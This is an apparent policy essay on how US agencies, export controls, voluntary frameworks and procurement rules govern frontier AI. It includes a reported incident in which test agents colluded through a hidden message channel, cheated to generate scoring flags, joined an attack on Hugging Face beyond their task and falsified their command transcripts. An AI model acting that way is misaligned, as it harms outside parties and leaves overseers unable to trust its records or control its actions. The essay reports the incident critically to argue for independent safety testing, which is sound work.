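OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree, because Commerce had just forced its rival Anthropic's models offline in one evening. This may not be the whole explanation, though, since OpenAI had reportedly been discussing the release with officials before the order against Anthropic.

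### What is secret about the framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it. In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

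Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But these reasons don't justify hiding who makes a decision, how long it may take or how a company can contest it.

In August, Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the framework, the export controls and the request to OpenAI together amount to licensing. He warned of hypothetical abuses, such as a president secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a company's model while letting a competitor release its own. He accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models.

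Conner is right that the government controlled when the public could use two powerful models that summer, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The evidence for a lasting system is weaker. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases happened within a month of each other, before officials had finished the framework, and people outside the government can't tell how officials have treated later models without seeing its text.

### The White House Accord

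On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the launch, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

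The deadlines came after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which The Jerusalem Post covered in December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

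Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who would check the auditors and called this a "giant loophole" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. But accreditation alone may not be enough, as FedRAMP found with the accredited assessors that Microsoft paid to review GCC High.

### Three bills in Congress

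By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill with six sponsors, announced in July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Representative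 Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. But it may be the only kind of control that works for open-weight models, because the government can't recall files that people have already downloaded. A power to block models after release is better suited to models that run on their developer's servers, such as Fable 5.

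The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and companies would probably release several more generations of models in that time.

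### How these controls compare with FedRAMP

| | Legal basis | What officials examine | Time limit | How a company can contest a decision | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Act of Congress (2022) | Security of a cloud service | No fixed limit; typical central review under five weeks in 2025 | Microsoft got a second review after objecting | List of approved services |
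| China's filing system | Government regulation (2023) | Mainly the content of answers | None in the 2023 rules | No appeal in the 2023 rules | List of approved services |
| US voluntary framework | Executive order | Hacking ability | Access for up to 30 days before release to partners | The order creates no enforceable rights | The order, but not the framework |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Risk of foreign military use | None; the controls lasted 18 days | Negotiation or a lawsuit | No published criteria |

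FedRAMP has the firmest legal basis of the three American systems, although a company that is refused loses only its government customers. Anthropic lost all its customers for the two models because of export controls, under a law that Commerce had never used in this way. The MONITOR Act would give approval before release a clear statutory basis. Anthropic itself has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

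Under the order, the government may have a model for at most 30 days before the company's partners get it, whereas FedRAMP took nearly five years to review Microsoft's GCC High. But the order doesn't require officials to reach a decision within that time, and it leaves the Commerce Department's other powers untouched. Commerce imposed controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, although the model had already gone through weeks of testing with the US government.

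## Can purchasing rules make frontier AI safer?

The argument for using purchasing to make AI safer is that the government is a large customer, so when an agency writes a safety requirement into its contracts, AI companies will meet it in the product they sell to everyone, because one version is cheaper to run than two. This doesn't require Congress to pass a law. The Federation of American Scientists makes this argument for state governments and calls contract language a "relatively low friction and politically viable tool". The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (2022) proposed that agencies raise ethical questions when they plan a purchase, invite bids, choose a winner and supervise the contract.

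Purchasing rules can make frontier AI safer only under four conditions. The government has to be a big enough customer that AI companies want to keep its business. Its review has to cover the dangers that matter. The changes it obtains have to reach the version the public uses. And the government has to want safer models, because it can use the same power to ask for fewer safeguards.

### Is the government a big enough customer?

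US agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI contracts over fiscal years 2022 to 2024, according to GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025). Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the company's stock market filing. Even if Anthropic had received all the federal commitments, which averaged about $470 million a quarter, they would have made up less than 3 percent of its revenue that quarter.

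The federal figure is old, and a newer count looks far larger. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* collected contracts that mention AI in their descriptions. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports the result for the Defense Department, whose AI contracts had a potential value of $90.7 billion. Spent evenly over five years, that would be about $4.5 billion a quarter, or 27 percent of Anthropic's revenue. But potential value is a maximum that the department may never spend, and most of the money is for technical and advisory services, so the labs would get only part of it.

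Anthropic's own forecast is a better guide to what one lab earns from government. In March 2026, its head of public sector sales told a court that he had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public sector customers that year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That is roughly $125 million a quarter, or 0.7 percent of what the company took in that summer. He also projected that the business would grow to several billion dollars within five years, so a lab may care more about government customers than their present spending suggests.

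Discounts like OpenAI's weaken the government's position further. An agency that pays so little can't withhold much if it dislikes how a model behaves, though it can still threaten to switch to a rival.

The government has more leverage over AI companies through its contractors. It committed about $793 billion to contracts of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026), and many of those contractors also buy AI. Anthropic forecast that its exclusion by the Pentagon would lead to losses several times its expected public sector sales, and some of the damage had no obvious connection to defence. The Standard reports that the dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million and that a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract.

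Anthropic made those claims in a lawsuit, and its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, when a court order had suspended most of the measures. Still, the claims suggest that a government can scare off a lab's private customers even where its rules don't apply. Anthropic argued that the supply chain designation covered Claude only when a customer used it directly in a Pentagon contract.

However, fear is a poor way to spread a safety standard. The customers who hesitated were worried about the Pentagon and had learned nothing new about Claude. A contractor can pass on a safety requirement only if the requirement specifies what to check.

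### Does the review look for the danger?

FedRAMP, the main federal review that an AI service goes through, examines how well a company protects a cloud service. It has little in common with a safety evaluation, which examines what the model can do and how it behaves when it has tools and a goal.

| | Cloud security review | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examine | The service that runs the model | The model and the agents built on it |
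| Main danger | Outsiders break in, or data leaks | The model helps a criminal or causes harm itself |
| Dangerous capabilities | Not tested | Can it write working attack code, or help with a biological weapon? |
| Deception | Is the company's evidence accurate? | Does the model hide what it did? |
| Behaviour as an agent | Who can log in, and what can they reach? | Does the agent stay within its task and its permissions? |
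| A new model | The existing approval can cover it | Needs new tests |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a good test case because one of its versions took part in a real attack in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate, and this account comes from its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On July 8, OpenAI began running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had got in. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

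Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they could leave each other messages by creating folders in the store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. On July 11, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. Agents also found a way to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained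 small fakes of this kind.

METR had three researchers at OpenAI for a total of six days. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts, so the exact numbers could be off. The broad account is well supported because the researchers had the agents' own messages.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Kelley that federal agencies got GPT-5.6 on July 10, a day after the public and a day before the attack began, though news of the government version didn't come out until August. OpenAI didn't need a new FedRAMP approval because its April approval covered the cloud service, whichever models ran on it.

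The attack doesn't seem to have slowed the rollout either. The Department of Health and Human Services got the models in late July, around the time the attack became public. On August 24, Amazon added the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, to its government cloud and advertised them for building autonomous coding agents, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A security approval gave agencies no way to judge how an agent built on GPT-5.6 would behave. None of this shows that an agency was in danger, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test and an agency's chatbot has far fewer chances to cause harm.

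FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded to the attack by telling vendors to invest more in security. SC Media reports that he wanted them to combine their security and engineering teams to keep up with AI-driven attacks. This is sensible advice for companies that might be attacked. It is also relevant to OpenAI, because the agents' message board depended on an ordinary security weakness in the package store. But faster patching doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack they knew was outside their task.

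Government testers had examined GPT-5.6 during separate talks over its public release, but FedRAMP's approval didn't depend on their findings. Axios described those talks as case-by-case negotiation.

### Do safer products reach everyone else?

In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) measured how a government's purchasing rules can change what private customers buy. They studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification based on points for features such as energy savings. The rules did not apply to private developers, so any change in private building would be a side effect.

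Cities that adopt such rules tend to be richer and greener to begin with. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 of them with 180 cities that had no such rule but had similar populations and shares of Priuses among their cars. The matched groups also looked similar in income, education and support for environmental ballot measures.

Private developers in the cities with a rule registered about 2.1 more LEED projects for each year since its adoption, which the economists describe as a 30 percent increase. Neighbouring cities without a rule had a 12 percent increase compared with their own matched group. Faster permits for green projects in the first city can't explain the neighbours' increase.

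The result was less certain when the economists followed the same cities over time. Private registrations still rose faster after a city adopted a rule, but the difference could have been due to chance. The increase in neighbouring cities was statistically significant.

The rules likely worked because city contracts guaranteed some demand for green buildings. Before that, developers didn't want to plan them until local architects and builders knew how to make them, and architects didn't want to pay for training until there was demand. The number of accredited professionals rose by about 22 percent, though the evidence for that figure is weaker.

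Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys a small share of the product, where buyers get little direct benefit, or where standards are already mature. The first warning clearly applies to AI. Government accounts for about 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, but a far smaller share of any leading AI lab's revenue.

Buyers benefit more from some kinds of AI safety than others. A company will pay for an agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in an email, just as tenants pay higher rents in green buildings. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help strangers build a weapon. Purchasing rules have more room to influence AI than green building because methods for testing agents are still new. If agencies required independent safety tests, more people might train as testers, and private customers could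 then hire them too.

Simcoe and Toffel also caution against treating LEED registration as proof of success, since it records a developer's intention to build green, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. An AI company could similarly earn a safety certificate without making its model much safer. Simcoe and Toffel note that a sharp pass mark can lower standards, because suppliers who would have done better may aim just above it.

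Software companies can also choose which customers get an improvement. A fix to Google's Workspace reaches agencies and the public together, but a company with a separate government edition can limit a fix to that edition.

Whether a government's AI safety rule also helps the public depends largely on where the vendor makes the change. If OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 itself to resist hijacking, everyone who uses that version of the model benefits, but a filter added only to government accounts doesn't help the public. Training a separate model for one customer costs more than adding a filter, so a safety rule is more likely to help the public if the vendor can meet it only by changing the model.

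### Does the government want safer models?

The Pentagon has used its purchasing power to loosen AI companies' safeguards. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy directed the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this directive as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so a model trained to refuse certain requests could be a problem for the department even if the contract allowed those requests.

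OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how this affects a lab that stays. The company kept what it calls a "safety stack", running its models only in the cloud, where it can monitor use and update the filters. But Tillipman points out that outsiders don't know whether a filter would stand if it blocked a lawful use. Sam Altman told staff he hoped the models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

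Altman was describing a race that favors the least demanding supplier. The green building case was the reverse, because government demand rewarded suppliers for meeting a higher standard.

Civilian purchasing has moved partly in the other direction. GSA dropped its proposed ban on refusals, and its final clause requires vendors to report weaker guardrails within seven days. Government policy therefore depends on which office writes the contract. The Pentagon may press a lab to remove a safeguard, and if the lab also sells to civilian agencies, it may have to report the removal to them.

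A change of administration could shift the balance again. Because GSA's clause needs no vote in Congress, requirements are easy for a government that cares about safety to add and for its successor to remove.

### What purchasing can't reach

Purchasing rules apply to what a government buys, and some of the most capable models are not for sale. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal to OpenAI, so an agency could have tested every product OpenAI sold without learning that this model existed.

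Internal models matter because labs use their own agents to write code and do research, which gives the agents access to the company's systems. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined whether an agent inside an AI company could deliberately cause harm, why it might try, and whether it would have the opportunity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published.

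A federal contract could require a vendor to report on its internal models, but controlling how the vendor uses them would be much harder. Its terms also wouldn't bind labs that sell nothing to the government, including foreign labs that publish open-weight models.

Purchasing checks can also miss tools that a government gets for free. Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government?* describes a US city whose AI partnership avoided the usual city council review because it involved no payment. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh then interviewed 19 employees in seven cities and found that purchasing practices varied widely. GSA's deal with OpenAI went through a formal purchasing programme, but a lab could offer a local government a free trial that never reaches the purchasing office.

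### The dispute over governing by contract

Tillipman makes the most detailed case against using contracts in place of law. She argues that a statute binds everyone and requires public debate, whereas a contract binds only the parties, who can rewrite it quickly. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days. After a public backlash, it announced amendments on social media, including a promise that the military would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. The full text was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the promise covered information about Americans that the system collected by accident.

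Her second objection is that enforcement comes too late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim money afterwards. Many military AI agreements appear to use a more flexible kind of contract called an "other transaction", which has no such procedure unless the parties write one in. A company could withdraw its model, but by then the government would already have used it in the way the company objected to.

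Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement, criticises the idea of "AI regulation by contract" in *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail* (Sanchez-Graells). One of his main arguments, according to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, is that a purchasing office normally works for the department that wants the product, so it is badly placed to stop that department from using it. The Justice Department's long fight to get Microsoft's GCC High approved supports this argument, because even FedRAMP, a separate office, gave way once enough agencies depended on the product.

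Supporters can reply that Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the choice for now is between a contract and nothing. This is a good reason to use contracts, but not to rely on them for questions such as domestic surveillance, where the government itself needs limits.

Tillipman doesn't reject purchasing rules altogether. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026), she accepts that the first draft of GSA's clause addressed real gaps, including the government's limited power to test models and limited rights to leave a supplier. She objected that GSA had combined these protections with political conditions and rules on where a model came from. She has also complained in *Lawfare* that procurement has become "the popular answer" for whatever Congress won't pass, even though contracting officers have to apply the resulting clauses to real vendors.

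FAS analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of their provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, 3.0 percent with cybersecurity and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. A critic could say that governments have for years been able to use contracts to make AI safer and have barely done so. FAS sees room for improvement, and the low figures suggest that most states haven't seriously tried.

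According to the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Giulia Cusenza has argued that scholars mostly overlook whether AI contracts deliver the benefits they expect. Counting clauses can't show whether they do, because an agency may never enforce a good clause.

Federal rules also make it harder for agencies to demand safety tests. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) reports that agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software. Lawfare explains that the rules for such purchases generally steer agencies towards the terms that private customers accept. An agency therefore has to justify requiring a demanding safety test that no bank or hospital asks for. GSA has shown that it can add unusual terms without a new law, but the default still favors ordinary commercial terms.

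Contracts seem best suited to reducing risks to the buyer, such as hijacking of its AI agents, because an agency has good reason to pay for tests of those risks and act on the results. The case for contracts is weaker when the victims are outside government, such as when a model helps criminals, and weakest when the government itself wants to do the harmful thing.

### What a clause that tested safety would contain

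GSA's clause lets agencies test a model for safety but doesn't require them to. It also sets no level of performance that a model must reach. A clause designed mainly for safety would need at least these terms:

- Evaluators test each new model before agencies use it, even if the cloud service already has approval. A vendor could not add a model the day after its public release without a safety result.
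- They test agents with the tools and permissions the agency plans to give them. Some tests contain hidden malicious instructions, and some tasks are impossible, since agents in the July incident often began to cheat when they got stuck.
- They keep a separate record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter, because an agent may falsify its own transcript.
- They measure dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, both with the safeguards on and after a serious attempt to get around them.
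- The government chooses and pays the evaluators, who can see the model's chain of thought.
- The contract sets limits in advance. An agent that obeys too many hidden instructions could still answer questions, for example, but could not send emails until the vendor fixed it.
- The vendor reports serious incidents involving any of its models, including internal ones, and says where the government version's safeguards differ from the public version's.

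The duty to report incidents would cover bad behaviour in a model the vendor hasn't changed, which the seven-day notice can miss. METR has proposed something similar for the whole industry, in which AI companies would log such incidents and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

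These tests would be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to study one incident, far more than most agencies could spend to check a chatbot they got for almost nothing. One central office would have to do the work and share the results, as FedRAMP does for security. It would also have to work quickly, since an agency stuck with an old model may be missing security improvements. A short test for chatbots and a longer one for agents would limit the delay.

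Some vendors might refuse a stricter clause. Ross Nodurft, head of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, told Will that even GSA's final clause has parts that could "hamper technology companies from participating" in the government market. A lab that earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from government could decide that stricter terms aren't worth the trouble. Labs would be more likely to agree if the government accepted tests they already allow, such as METR's, and added only those its agencies need. The labs could then show the same results to banks, hospitals and other customers that worry about what an agent might do with access to their systems.
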